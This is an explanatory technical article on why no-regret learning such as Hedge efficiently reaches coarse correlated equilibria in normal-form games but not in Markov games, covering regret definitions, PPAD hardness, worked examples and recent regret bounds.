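# Why no-regret learning is efficient in normal-form games but not in Markov games

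## Games, policies, regret and equilibrium

In no-regret learning, a player makes the same kind of decision many times, shifting after each round towards the choices that have done well so far. The player's regret is the gap between the total reward they earned and what they would have earned by making the best single choice in every round. Game theorists have studied rules that keep regret small since the 1950s, because when every player of a one-shot game follows such a rule, their average play approaches a kind of equilibrium. For one-shot games, there have long been efficient algorithms that each player can run independently and that make everyone's regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked whether such algorithms also exist for Markov games, where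 play runs over several steps and the players' actions change the situation they face next (Problem 1.1). They proved that no such algorithm exists in general unless every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems, can be solved efficiently.

### The two kinds of game

A normal-form game has $m$ players. The players act simultaneously, each player $i$ picking one action from a finite set $A_i$ and receiving a payoff that depends on everyone's actions. The game consists of $m$ payoff tables, one per player, with a number between 0 and 1 for every combination of actions. If the players randomize according to a joint distribution $\sigma$, player $i$'s expected payoff is $u_i(\sigma)$.

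A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, adds time and circumstance. It has a finite set of $S$ states, a horizon $H$ (the number of steps), an action set for each player, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and for each step $h$ two further ingredients: rewards $R_{i,h}(s,\mathbf{a})$ and transition probabilities $P_h(s' \mid s,\mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action. One complete play, called an episode, goes like this:

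1. The first state $s_1$ comes from $\mu$.
2. At step $h$ every player sees the state $s_h$, and all of them choose actions simultaneously, which gives the joint action $\mathbf{a}_h$.
3. Player $i$ receives $R_{i,h}(s_h,\mathbf{a}_h)$, and the next state comes from $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h,\mathbf{a}_h)$.
4. After step $H$ the episode ends, and the next one starts afresh from $\mu$.

Nothing carries over between episodes except what the players have learned. Foster and colleagues keep each reward between $-1/H$ and $1/H$, so an episode's total reward lies between $-1$ and $1$ and errors are comparable between long and short games.

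A Markov game with one state and one step is a normal-form game, in which the players choose simultaneously once and then receive payoffs. Both restrictions matter. A game with one state and many steps is a repeated game, in which a player can still react to what happened in earlier steps.

### Policies

A policy is a rule for playing an episode. A Markov policy chooses a distribution over actions based only on the step and the current state. A history-dependent policy may also depend on the past states and the player's own past actions and rewards in the same episode, so every Markov policy is also a history-dependent policy. The value $V_i(\sigma)$ is player $i$'s expected total reward over an episode when the players follow the joint policy $\sigma$.

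Foster and colleagues show how much memory can be worth with a game that has one state, two steps and two players, each with actions 1 and 2. At the first step, player 1 earns 1/2 if player 2 picks action 1, whatever player 1 does. At the second step, player 1 earns 1/2 if the two actions match. Player 2 picks its first action by flipping a fair coin and repeats that action at the second step. A Markov policy for player 1 cannot use what happened at the first step to choose its second action, so it matches half the time and has value $\tfrac12(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=\tfrac12$. But player 1's first reward reveals player 2's action, so a policy that plays 1 at the second step after a reward of 1/2, and 2 after a reward of 0, matches every time and has value $\tfrac12(\tfrac12+1)=\tfrac34$.

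This gap can arise even when player 2 has no memory within an episode. Suppose that player 2 plays action 1 at both steps in odd-numbered episodes and action 2 at both steps in even-numbered ones. Each of these is a Markov policy. Over many episodes, the best fixed Markov policy for player 1 still averages 1/2, while the policy that uses its first reward to choose its second action still averages 3/4, because the first reward reveals which policy player 2 is using in that episode. Much of the difficulty of Markov games comes from the possibility of learning about the opponent's policy during an episode.

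A product policy is a joint policy in which the players randomize independently. In the example, if each player picks their second action by flipping a private fair coin, they match half the time. If they both use one public coin instead, they always match, but the joint policy is not a product policy. Players in a product policy can still respond to what they see. For example, player 1's reward-reading policy and player 2's repeating policy together form a product policy, and under it the players also always match.

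Any Markov game is also a very large normal-form game in which each "action" is a complete policy. In principle, one can therefore apply an algorithm for normal-form games to it, but the number of policies makes this impractical. A player with two actions, ten states and ten steps has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic Markov policies. There are far more deterministic history-dependent policies, because such a policy makes a separate choice for each possible history, and there are about five trillion histories at the last step alone, even when histories exclude rewards.

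### Regret

Let $\sigma^{(1)},\dots,\sigma^{(T)}$ be the joint strategies that the players use in $T$ rounds of a normal-form game, and write $\sigma_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. Player $i$'s regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T}=\max_{a\in A_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i\big(a,\sigma_{-i}^{(t)}\big)-u_i\big(\sigma^{(t)}\big)\Big].$$

In a Markov game the rounds become episodes, and the fixed action becomes a fixed policy:

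$$\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V_i\big(\pi,\sigma_{-i}^{(t)}\big)-V_i\big(\sigma^{(t)}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all of player $i$'s history-dependent policies. The comparison policy must be the same in every episode, but it can react to what happens within an episode. So in the alternating example, if player 1 follows Markov policies that ignore the alternation, player 1 has regret $T/4$ after an even number $T$ of episodes, even though no fixed Markov policy would have done better.

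The definition also holds the other players' policies fixed, so it does not account for how they would have adapted in later episodes if player $i$ had behaved differently in this one. Within an episode, however, if an opponent's policy is history-dependent, the value $V_i(\pi,\sigma_{-i}^{(t)})$ reflects that opponent's reactions to $\pi$, including hostile ones.

A learner is "no-regret" if its regret is sublinear, meaning that $\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T}/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. In a normal-form game, Hedge keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

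### Equilibrium, and its equivalence with low regret

An $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium is a product policy $\sigma$ from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating alone. A coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE, relaxes this by allowing correlated play. A mediator draws a joint policy from a distribution $P$ that everyone knows, then tells each player its part. Before the draw, a player may opt out and commit to its own policy while the others keep following the mediator. The distribution is an $\varepsilon$-CCE if no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by opting out. *Computation and Learning of Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Golowich, 2023) describes a Nash equilibrium as a CCE that is also a product policy.

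Low regret for every player and approximate CCE are the same thing, and the proof takes only a few lines. Given the $T$ joint policies $\sigma^{(1)},\dots,\sigma^{(T)}$, let $\bar\sigma$ be their uniform mixture: the mediator draws one number $t$ between 1 and $T$, each equally likely, and the players follow $\sigma^{(t)}$ for the whole episode. Player $i$'s expected reward under the mixture is the plain average

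$$V_i(\bar\sigma)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_i\big(\sigma^{(t)}\big).$$

If player $i$ opts out in favour of a policy $\pi$, the others still follow their parts of $\sigma^{(t)}$, and since player $i$ committed to $\pi$ without knowing $t$, its expected reward is again an average:

$$V_i(\pi,\bar\sigma_{-i})=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_i\big(\pi,\sigma_{-i}^{(t)}\big).$$

Subtract the first from the second and take the maximum over $\pi$. The result is

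$$\max_{\pi}V_i(\pi,\bar\sigma_{-i})-V_i(\bar\sigma)=\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T}}{T}.$$

The left side is player $i$'s best gain from opting out. It is at most $\varepsilon$ for every player exactly when every player's regret is at most $\varepsilon T$. The argument does not depend on the number of steps, so it covers both normal-form games and Markov games.

Matching pennies shows that a CCE can be a mixture of action pairs that are all far from a Nash equilibrium. Two players each show heads or tails; player 1 earns 1 if the coins match, and player 2 earns 1 if they differ. Suppose that over four rounds they show heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. Each player wins twice, and neither would have won more often by showing the same face every time. Both regrets are therefore zero, and the uniform mixture of the four action pairs is an exact CCE. In every round, however, the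 loser would have gained by switching, so none of the four pairs is close to a Nash equilibrium.

A CCE is called sparse if it is a uniform mixture of a small number $T$ of product policies. By the equivalence just proved, finding one is the same as finding a sequence of $T$ product policies under which every player has low regret. At $T=1$ a sparse CCE is a Nash equilibrium. Every finite-horizon Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in Markov policies, which can be built backwards from the last step, so a sparse CCE exists for every $T$. Polynomial-time methods can compute CCEs of Markov games if the CCE need not be sparse. Foster and colleagues traced the difficulty to computing a CCE that is also sparse.

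Independent learners play a product policy in every episode. Before episode $t$, player $i$ chooses a policy $\sigma_i^{(t)}$ from its own observations in episodes 1 to $t-1$, without knowing what the others have chosen for episode $t$. Any randomness it uses during the episode is private. The joint policy is therefore the product $\sigma^{(t)}=\sigma_1^{(t)}\times\dots\times\sigma_m^{(t)}$. The mixture over all $T$ episodes is still usually correlated, because the players' policies change together over time as each responds to the others.

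A proof that sparse CCEs are hard to compute therefore rules out not only independent learning but also a central program that controls all the players and just has to output a sequence of product policies.

### What "efficient" means, and under which conditions

An algorithm is efficient here if it brings every player's average regret down to $\varepsilon$ with a number of episodes and a running time that are both polynomial in the number of states, the horizon, the number of actions per player and $1/\varepsilon$. The running time may also grow with the number of bits in the rewards and transition probabilities. The definition uses actions per player, not joint actions, because one attraction of independent learning is that each player need only keep track of its own actions. Twenty players with two actions each have over a million joint actions. A history-dependent policy may cover trillions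 of histories, too many to write down a separate action distribution for each, so Foster and colleagues require a program of bounded size that computes the distribution from the history.

What a learner can guarantee also depends on its opponents. A guarantee against arbitrary opponents must hold even if they act maliciously or adapt to the learner, while a guarantee in self-play need only hold when all players run the same algorithm. Problem 1.1 asks only for the self-play guarantee because it is enough for convergence to equilibrium. In normal-form games, Hedge and related algorithms meet the stronger standard. In Markov games, it was already known that no efficient algorithm could meet that standard, so the remaining question was about self-play.

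The regret a learner can achieve also depends on its feedback. With full feedback, it learns after each round what reward each of its actions would have earned. With bandit feedback, it learns only the reward of the action it chose, so it must spend some rounds exploring. In a normal-form game with $n$ actions, full feedback allows regret of order $\sqrt{T\log n}$, while bandit feedback raises this to order $\sqrt{Tn}$, up to logarithmic factors. In the Markov-game counterpart of bandit feedback, each player observes the states it passes through and its own actions and rewards.

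The difficulty also depends on whether the algorithm knows the game. If it does, the only possible obstacle is computation, because with unlimited time it could compute a Nash equilibrium, have everyone play it in every episode, and incur no regret. If it has to learn the rewards and transitions by playing, it may also have too little information. This is a mild obstacle when the number of players is fixed, because polynomially many episodes are enough to estimate the whole game, but it becomes serious as the number of players grows.

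Foster and colleagues proved their computational results for a known game, in self-play, with central control permitted. These are the easiest conditions for an algorithm, so an impossibility result proved under them also holds under harder ones.

### PPAD

Their results depend on a belief about PPAD, a class of search problems. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite normal-form game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty is in finding one. The theory of NP-complete problems fits such a search badly because it concerns yes-or-no questions, and the answer to whether an equilibrium exists is always yes.

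PPAD is the class of search problems that one can translate, in polynomial time, into a single problem called End-of-the-Line. An instance of End-of-the-Line is a directed graph with $2^k$ nodes, too many to list. Two small circuits compute each node's predecessor and successor, if any, and no node has more than one of each, so the graph consists of paths and loops. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another node where some path begins or ends. Such a node must exist because the graph is finite, so the path from the given node must end. Following that path will find its end, but this may take on the order of $2^k$ steps, and nobody knows a general polynomial-time algorithm.

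Computing a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) recounts that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for four-player games, two teams independently proved it for three players, and Chen and Deng settled the two-player case. Finding a close approximation is also hard. Chen, Deng and Teng showed in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that no algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ actions in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Such proofs use reductions, showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Foster and colleagues also use a reduction, turning a fast method for sparse CCEs of Markov games into a fast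 method for Nash equilibria of normal-form games.

The assumption that some problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm, written PPAD ≠ P, is unproved. Proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, which Lance Fortnow still considered the biggest open problem in mathematics in December 2026 (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). The assumption does have some independent support, as *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) cites work that derives the hardness of PPAD from cryptographic assumptions. For history-dependent policies, Foster and colleagues need the slightly stronger assumption that randomized polynomial-time algorithms fail too, written PPAD ⊄ RP.

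Neither assumption covers constant accuracy, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number such as 0.01 that does not shrink as the game grows. At constant accuracy, a known algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in quasi-polynomial time, $n^{O(\log n)}$. For $n=1024$ and logarithms to base 2, $n^{\log n}$ is $2^{100}$, compared with $2^{30}$ for $n^3$ and $2^{1024}$ for $2^n$. Showing that no algorithm can do much better requires a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. It states that solving End-of-the-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where $n$ is now the length of the circuits' description and the tilde hides logarithmic factors in the exponent. Rubinstein proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) that, under this hypothesis, two-player Nash needs time $n^{\log^{1-o(1)}n}$ at some constant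 accuracy, which nearly matches the algorithm. That constant is small, whereas polynomial-time algorithms now reach an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.31 for payoffs between 0 and 1, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

The Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD is different from the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false. The original is about 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula made of three-part clauses. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to polynomial factors, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This does not refute the hypothesis for PPAD, because the algorithm saves only a polylogarithmic factor in the exponent and, as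 Deng and colleagues observe, the bound $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ already allows savings of that size. The bound would not allow a saving of a whole power of $n$. Foster and colleagues use the hypothesis for PPAD only to extend one of their results to constant accuracy, and their main theorems on computation rest on PPAD ≠ P and PPAD ⊄ RP.

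## Hedge in a normal-form game

Hedge, also called exponential weights or multiplicative weights, is the standard rule for keeping regret low in a normal-form game. For each action, the player tracks the total payoff that action would have earned if played in every round so far. The player then picks an action at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with these totals.

Take one player with $n$ actions, and let $g_t(a)=u_i(a,\sigma_{-i}^{(t)})$ be the payoff, between 0 and 1, that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ against the others' strategies. The running total is $G_t(a)=g_1(a)+\dots+g_t(a)$, with $G_0(a)=0$. In round $t$ the player chooses action $a$ with probability

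$$p_t(a)=\frac{e^{\eta G_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta G_{t-1}(b)}}.$$

The positive number $\eta$ is the learning rate. All actions are equally likely in round 1, and after that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their totals. If $\eta$ is very large, the player almost always picks the current leader, which an opponent can exploit, and if $\eta$ is very small, the player hardly learns.

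Whatever the other players do, Hedge guarantees

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The proof follows the sum of the weights, $W_t=\sum_a e^{\eta G_t(a)}$, from the first round to the last.

1. At the start $W_0=n$, because every total is zero. At the end $W_T$ is at least as large as its largest term, so $\ln W_T\ge\eta\max_a G_T(a)$.
2. In round $t$ the weight of action $a$ grows by the factor $e^{\eta g_t(a)}$, and $p_t(a)$ is that action's share of $W_{t-1}$. Hence $W_t/W_{t-1}=\sum_a p_t(a)e^{\eta g_t(a)}$. This is the average of $e^{\eta X}$, where $X$ is the payoff of an action drawn from $p_t$.
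3. Hoeffding's lemma gives $\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{\eta X}\le\eta\,\mathbb{E}X+\eta^2/8$ for any random $X$ between 0 and 1. To see why, set $\psi(s)=\ln\mathbb{E}\,e^{sX}$. Then $\psi(0)=0$ and $\psi'(0)=\mathbb{E}X$, and $\psi''(s)$ is the variance of $X$ under probabilities tilted by $e^{sX}$. A variable between 0 and 1 has variance at most $1/4$ under any distribution, so Taylor's theorem adds at most $\tfrac12\eta^2\cdot\tfrac14$.
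4. Adding up the rounds gives $\ln W_T-\ln n\le\eta\sum_t\sum_a p_t(a)g_t(a)+\eta^2T/8$. The double sum is the player's total expected payoff. Putting in the lower bound on $\ln W_T$ from step 1 and dividing by $\eta$ gives the claim.

The two terms are equal when $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln n/T}$, and the bound is then $\sqrt{T\ln n/2}$. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. Having 1,000 actions would raise this bound only to about 186. A player who does not know $T$ in advance can restart with a new $\eta$ each time the number of rounds doubles, which increases the bound by a constant factor.

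### Four rounds by hand

A worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and a manager chooses whether to inspect or trust. In each cell below, the worker's payoff comes first.

| | Inspect | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1 |
| **Shirk** | 0, 3/4 | 1, 0 |

The payoffs add up to different amounts in different cells, so the game is not zero-sum. Suppose both players run Hedge with $\eta=\ln 4$, so an action whose total payoff leads by 1/2 is played with odds of 2 to 1. In round 1 both randomize evenly. Working and shirking would each have earned the worker 1/2, so the worker's odds stay even. Inspecting would have earned the manager 3/4 and trusting 1/2, so in round 2 the manager inspects with odds of $4^{1/4}\approx1.41$ to 1. After round 2 inspecting leads by 1/2, and the manager's odds of inspecting rise to 2 to 1. The manager inspected with probability above 1/2 in round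 2, so the worker begins to favor working in round 3.

| Round | Probability of work | Probability of inspection | Worker's expected payoff | Manager's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.457 | 0.646 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.667 | 0.422 | 0.677 |
| 4 | 0.587 | 0.731 | 0.405 | 0.706 |

Over the four rounds the worker earns 1.78 and would have earned 2 by always working, a regret of 0.22. The manager earns 2.65 and would have earned 3 by always inspecting, a regret of 0.35. For this $\eta$ and $T$, Hedge guarantees a regret of at most 1.19.

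The uniform mixture of the four rounds puts probability 0.331 on work and inspect, 0.198 on work and trust, 0.290 on shirk and inspect, and 0.181 on shirk and trust. If a mediator draws from this mixture, the worker's expected payoff is 0.446 from following it and 0.5 from always working. The manager's is 0.664 from following it and 0.75 from always inspecting. The manager gains more by opting out, about 0.086, which is a quarter of the manager's regret over the four rounds, so the mixture is an $\varepsilon$-CCE for $\varepsilon=0.087$. The mixture is slightly correlated, because independent players with the same overall frequencies would reach work and inspect with probability 0.328. With 10,000 rounds and a suitably smaller $\eta$, the guaranteed gap falls to 0.006. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the worker works three quarters of the time and the manager inspects half the time,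 but play need not settle there for the guarantee to hold.

### What the proof relies on

A player's expected payoff in a round, $\sum_a p(a)g_t(a)$, is linear in the player's strategy $p$. Over $T$ rounds, a fixed strategy $p$ would therefore have earned $\sum_a p(a)G_T(a)$, whatever the opponents did and in whatever order, so the $n$ running totals $G_T(a)$ are all the player needs to know about the past. Linearity also means that no fixed mixed strategy beats the best single action in hindsight, so comparing with single actions is enough. Running totals are not enough in a Markov game with changing opponents, because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so adding up the transitions of several episodes does not give the policy's total value.

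The player stores $n$ numbers and, once it has the payoffs each round, updates them in on the order of $n$ operations. Neither the storage nor the number of operations depends on the number of opponents.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

With bandit feedback, the player sees only the payoff of the action it chose, so it has to estimate the rest of the payoff vector. The estimates use losses, $\ell_t(a)=1-g_t(a)$. If the player chose $a$ in round $t$, it estimates the loss of $a$ as $\ell_t(a)/p_t(a)$ and the loss of every other action as zero. Each estimate is correct on average, because the estimate for $a$ is $\ell_t(a)/p_t(a)$ with probability $p_t(a)$ and zero otherwise. Running Hedge on these estimates gives the algorithm Exp3.

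Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies, because an estimate can be very large when $p_t(a)$ is small. The proof uses $e^{-x}\le1-x+x^2/2$ instead, which holds for every $x\ge0$, and the price is the expected value of $\sum_a p_t(a)\hat\ell_t(a)^2$, where $\hat\ell_t$ is the vector of estimates. Action $a$ contributes $p_t(a)\cdot p_t(a)\cdot(\ell_t(a)/p_t(a))^2=\ell_t(a)^2\le1$, so the sum is at most $n$. Compared with any fixed action, the player's expected regret is at most

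$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{\eta nT}{2},$$

which is $\sqrt{2Tn\ln n}$ at the best $\eta$. For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds this is 679, or 0.068 a round, about six times the figure for full feedback.

The bound depends on the player's own number of actions but not on the other players. In a game of twenty players with two actions each, every player stores two weights and has an expected regret of at most 167 after 10,000 rounds.

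### Faster rates when everyone learns

*Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that no learner can guarantee regret of lower order than $\sqrt{T\log n}$ against an adversary who chooses every payoff vector with full knowledge of the algorithm. Self-play is more favourable because an action's expected payoff changes between rounds only when the other players change their strategies. Players with a small learning rate change their strategies slowly, so the latest payoff vector is a good forecast of the next one. Optimistic Hedge therefore counts the latest vector twice, with $p_{t+1}(a)$ proportional to $e^{\eta(G_t(a)+g_t(a))}$. The fast rates below all assume that every player runs the same algorithm and sees the exact expected payoff of each of its actions after every round.

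For $\eta\le1/8$, a player running Optimistic Hedge has

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\le\frac{\ln n}{\eta}+\frac{2\eta}{3}D-\frac{\eta}{3}V.$$

$V$ is the sum over rounds of the variance, across actions, of the previous round's payoffs, and $D$ is the same sum for the change in payoffs since the previous round. Both variances use the player's current probabilities. If $D \le V/2 + B$ for a constant $B$, the last two terms contribute at most $2\eta B/3$. The regret bound is then close to $\ln n/\eta$, so proving this inequality for a larger learning rate gives a smaller bound.

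In 2015 Syrgkanis, Agarwal, Luo and Schapire used an inequality of this type to reduce the regret to order $T^{1/4}$. In 2021 Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved a polylogarithmic bound, of order $m\log n\,\log^4T$ for $m$ players. The next big improvement for the unmodified algorithm was a bound of order $\sqrt m\,\log n\,\log T$, which Ha proved in September 2026 in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026). It uses a learning rate equal to a constant divided by $\sqrt m\log T$, so the players must fix $T$ in advance. Later that month, Ha's *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) proved that, for any given numbers of players and actions, every sufficiently small learning rate keeps the regret below a constant for all $T$. The proof is non-constructive and doesn't estimate how the constant grows with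 the size of the game.

Dagan and colleagues settled much of that question in November. With two players and a learning rate of $c/n$, for a small constant $c$, each player's regret is of order $n\log n$ at every $T$. No such bound is possible with three players, because for every learning rate up to an absolute constant and every sufficiently large $n$, there is a three-player game with $n$ actions per player in which one player's regret reaches $2^{\Omega(n)}$. If the learning rate exceeds about $n2^{-n/8}$, this regret can grow linearly in $T$. Ha's logarithmic bound and the horizon-independent bound are both consistent with this result, because Ha's learning rate shrinks as $T$ grows and the horizon-independent bound applies only to learning rates so small that $\ln n/\eta$ is exponential in $n$.

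The bad game exploits the forecast. A third player, the observer, has payoffs that depend only on what player 1 does. Suppose the first half of the observer's actions beats the second half by $\alpha,0,-\alpha,0$ in successive rounds, and this pattern repeats. Measured in total payoff, the observer's tilt towards the first half is then $0,2\alpha,\alpha,-\alpha$ in those rounds, so the observer is neutral when the first half is better and leans towards it when it is worse. Both halves earn the same total over the cycle and the observer earns less, so its regret grows with every repetition. Making players 1 and 2 cycle that fast is hard because a small learning rate slows their cycling. Dagan and colleagues chain together blocks of eight actions, each cycling twice as fast as the one before. About $\log_2(1/\eta)$ blocks bring the period down to four rounds, which gives the exponential in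 $n/8$.

Changes to the algorithm avoid this problem. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) replaces Hedge with a form of regret matching, in which a player weights each action by how much better it would have done than the player's actual play. The method multiplies these weights by a correction based on the previous round, and guarantees every player regret of at most $96\sqrt m\,(2+\ln n)$ at every $T$. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) keeps the Hedge update but lets each player's learning rate adapt. A player who is doing much better than every fixed action learns more slowly, which keeps the other players' payoffs predictable. The regret bound is $5120\sqrt m\ln n$, also at every $T$.

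Constant regret bounds improve on Hedge's bound only in long runs. For two players with ten actions each, Soleymani and Piliouras guarantee a regret of at most 584, which is worse than plain Hedge's guarantee until about 300,000 rounds. Ha and Luo's bound is worse until about 240 million rounds. Hedge is guaranteed to reach a 0.01-CCE after 11,500 rounds, and the method of Soleymani and Piliouras after 58,400. For a 0.0001-CCE, the guarantees require 115 million rounds for Hedge and 5.8 million for their method.

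How much lower could the regret go? In November 2026 Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, answered this for two-player zero-sum games, also called matrix games, and deterministic learning rules. Let the players have $n_1$ and $n_2$ actions, with payoffs between $-1$ and 1. For every pair of deterministic rules there is a payoff matrix on which the larger of the two regrets is at least

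$$\tfrac1{24}\min\{T,\log_2\min\{n_1,n_2\}\}.$$

If both players have 1,024 actions, this is 0.42 from the tenth round on. Optimistic Hedge has regret of order $\log(n_1n_2)$ in such games, so it is optimal up to a constant factor when both players have the same number of actions. For games where the numbers differ, but not too extremely, Tsuchiya proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{\log n_1\log n_2}$, which players can match if they know each other's number of actions. If one player has only two actions, some learning rules keep both players' regrets below a constant, however many actions the other has.

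Tsuchiya builds the bad matrix while the two algorithms run. After each round he adds a simple matrix that leaves all the earlier feedback unchanged, so the algorithms would have made the same choices if they had faced the final matrix from the start. Each addition raises a lower bound on the sum of the regrets by 1/3 but uses up about half of the remaining actions, so the construction can last only about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The argument relies on the players' missing information and doesn't bound computing time. Players who knew the matrix could compute a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game in polynomial time and have no regret.

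### How few rounds can be enough?

When players know a general-sum game, computation limits how few rounds they need to reach low regret. Zero regret after one round would require them to play a Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to compute. Hedge achieves average regret $\varepsilon$ after $\ln n/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, so an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE that mixes about that many product strategies is easy to find. Little is known about what polynomial-time algorithms can achieve with a number of rounds between these two.

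*On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis et al., 2023), presented at ITCS 2024, gives a partial answer. Its result for all polynomial-time learners concerns extensive-form games, which unfold along a tree and in which players may not see one another's moves. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, there are such games with $N$ nodes in which these learners need at least $2^{(\log N)^{1/2-o(1)}}$ rounds to bring average regret below a certain constant.

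For normal-form games, the lower bound covers only Hedge, Optimistic Hedge and other rules that a computer can simulate efficiently on a game tree. A tree's normal form can have exponentially many actions, so $\log n$ replaces $N$ and the bound becomes $2^{(\log\log n)^{1/2-o(1)}}$ rounds. Hedge needs on the order of $\log n = 2^{\log\log n}$ rounds. With a billion actions, and ignoring the $o(1)$, the lower bound is below 5, while $\log_2 n$ is about 30. For extensive-form games, *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* later resolved a question that Anagnostides and colleagues had left open. Its lower bound nearly matches the known algorithms and holds even for CCE.

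As of November 2024, no non-trivial lower bound was known for arbitrary polynomial-time learners in normal-form games, even for $T=2$, where the goal is a CCE that mixes two product strategies, according to *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024). The paper proves hardness only when the players' total payoff must also come close to the best that any $T$-sparse CCE achieves. In two-player games with $n$ actions each, this problem is NP-hard at inverse-polynomial accuracy for $T$ up to $n^{1-\delta}$, for any constant $\delta>0$. This range of $T$ can't be extended much, because any joint distribution is a mixture of $n$ product strategies, so once $T$ reaches $n$, linear programming finds the best CCE in polynomial time.

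In the same month, Anagnostides and colleagues published *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games*, which drops the payoff requirement but covers correlated equilibrium, a stricter concept than CCE. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deviating even after seeing the action the mediator recommends. They ruled out one broad family of algorithms, based on the sum-of-squares hierarchy of semidefinite programs, for finding such equilibria as mixtures of up to $n^{1-o(1)}$ product strategies at inverse-polynomial accuracy. Their argument needs deviations that depend on the recommendation, and they remark that it does not seem to extend to CCE.

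The 2026 literature comes close to the question but does not answer it. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) shows that, over a range of $\varepsilon$, an $\varepsilon$-CCE must use on the order of $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ action pairs in the worst case. That limits players who each pick a single action per round, but a single product strategy can spread over many action pairs. In a zero-sum game, one product strategy, the Nash equilibrium, is always enough. Tsuchiya's November 2026 review of regret lower bounds mentions no progress on sparse CCE, so the problem still appears to be open. For Markov games, Foster and colleagues ruled out every polynomial number of product policies.

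### Every policy as an action

Hedge applies unchanged to a Markov game if each deterministic policy counts as one action. The earlier player with ten states, ten steps and two actions has $2^{100}$ deterministic Markov policies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 69.3. If an episode's total reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret after 10,000 episodes is at most $\sqrt{10{,}000\times69.3/2}$, or about 590, which is 0.059 per episode. The same bound holds when the comparison includes randomized Markov policies. A player meets each combination of state and step at most once per episode, so a policy's value is linear in its action probabilities at that combination, and some deterministic policy is always among the best.

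The player cannot store $10^{30}$ weights. At eight bytes each they would take about $10^{31}$ bytes, and a billion computers with a terabyte apiece hold $10^{21}$. The player would also need the value of every policy after each episode. Other standard methods have the same problem. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that the known algorithms for correlated equilibria need each player's number of pure strategies to be polynomial in the size of the game's description, and they list stochastic games among those that violate this condition. For such games, the linear programs for correlated equilibria have exponentially many variables and constraints.

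An algorithm can be efficient even when the number of weights is huge. In extensive-form games, a player can have exponentially many pure strategies, but Ha and Luo's algorithm and Optimistic Hedge can both run in time polynomial in the size of the tree, because sums over the tree's nodes replace the list of weights. This does not make them efficient for Markov games in general, because a tree that represents a Markov game needs a separate node for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon.

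The bound of 590 also covers only Markov policies, whereas regret in a Markov game is measured against history-dependent policies too. A deterministic history-dependent policy chooses an action at each of about $5.4\times10^{12}$ histories, of which $10\cdot20^9$ are at the last step, so the logarithm of the number of such policies is about $3.7\times10^{12}$. Hedge's regret bound for 10,000 episodes is then 137 million, far above the largest possible regret of 10,000. Many of these policies behave identically, because a deterministic policy's past actions are determined by the states it has seen. Merging the duplicates still leaves a choice for each of 11 billion state sequences, and the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about four billion episodes have passed.

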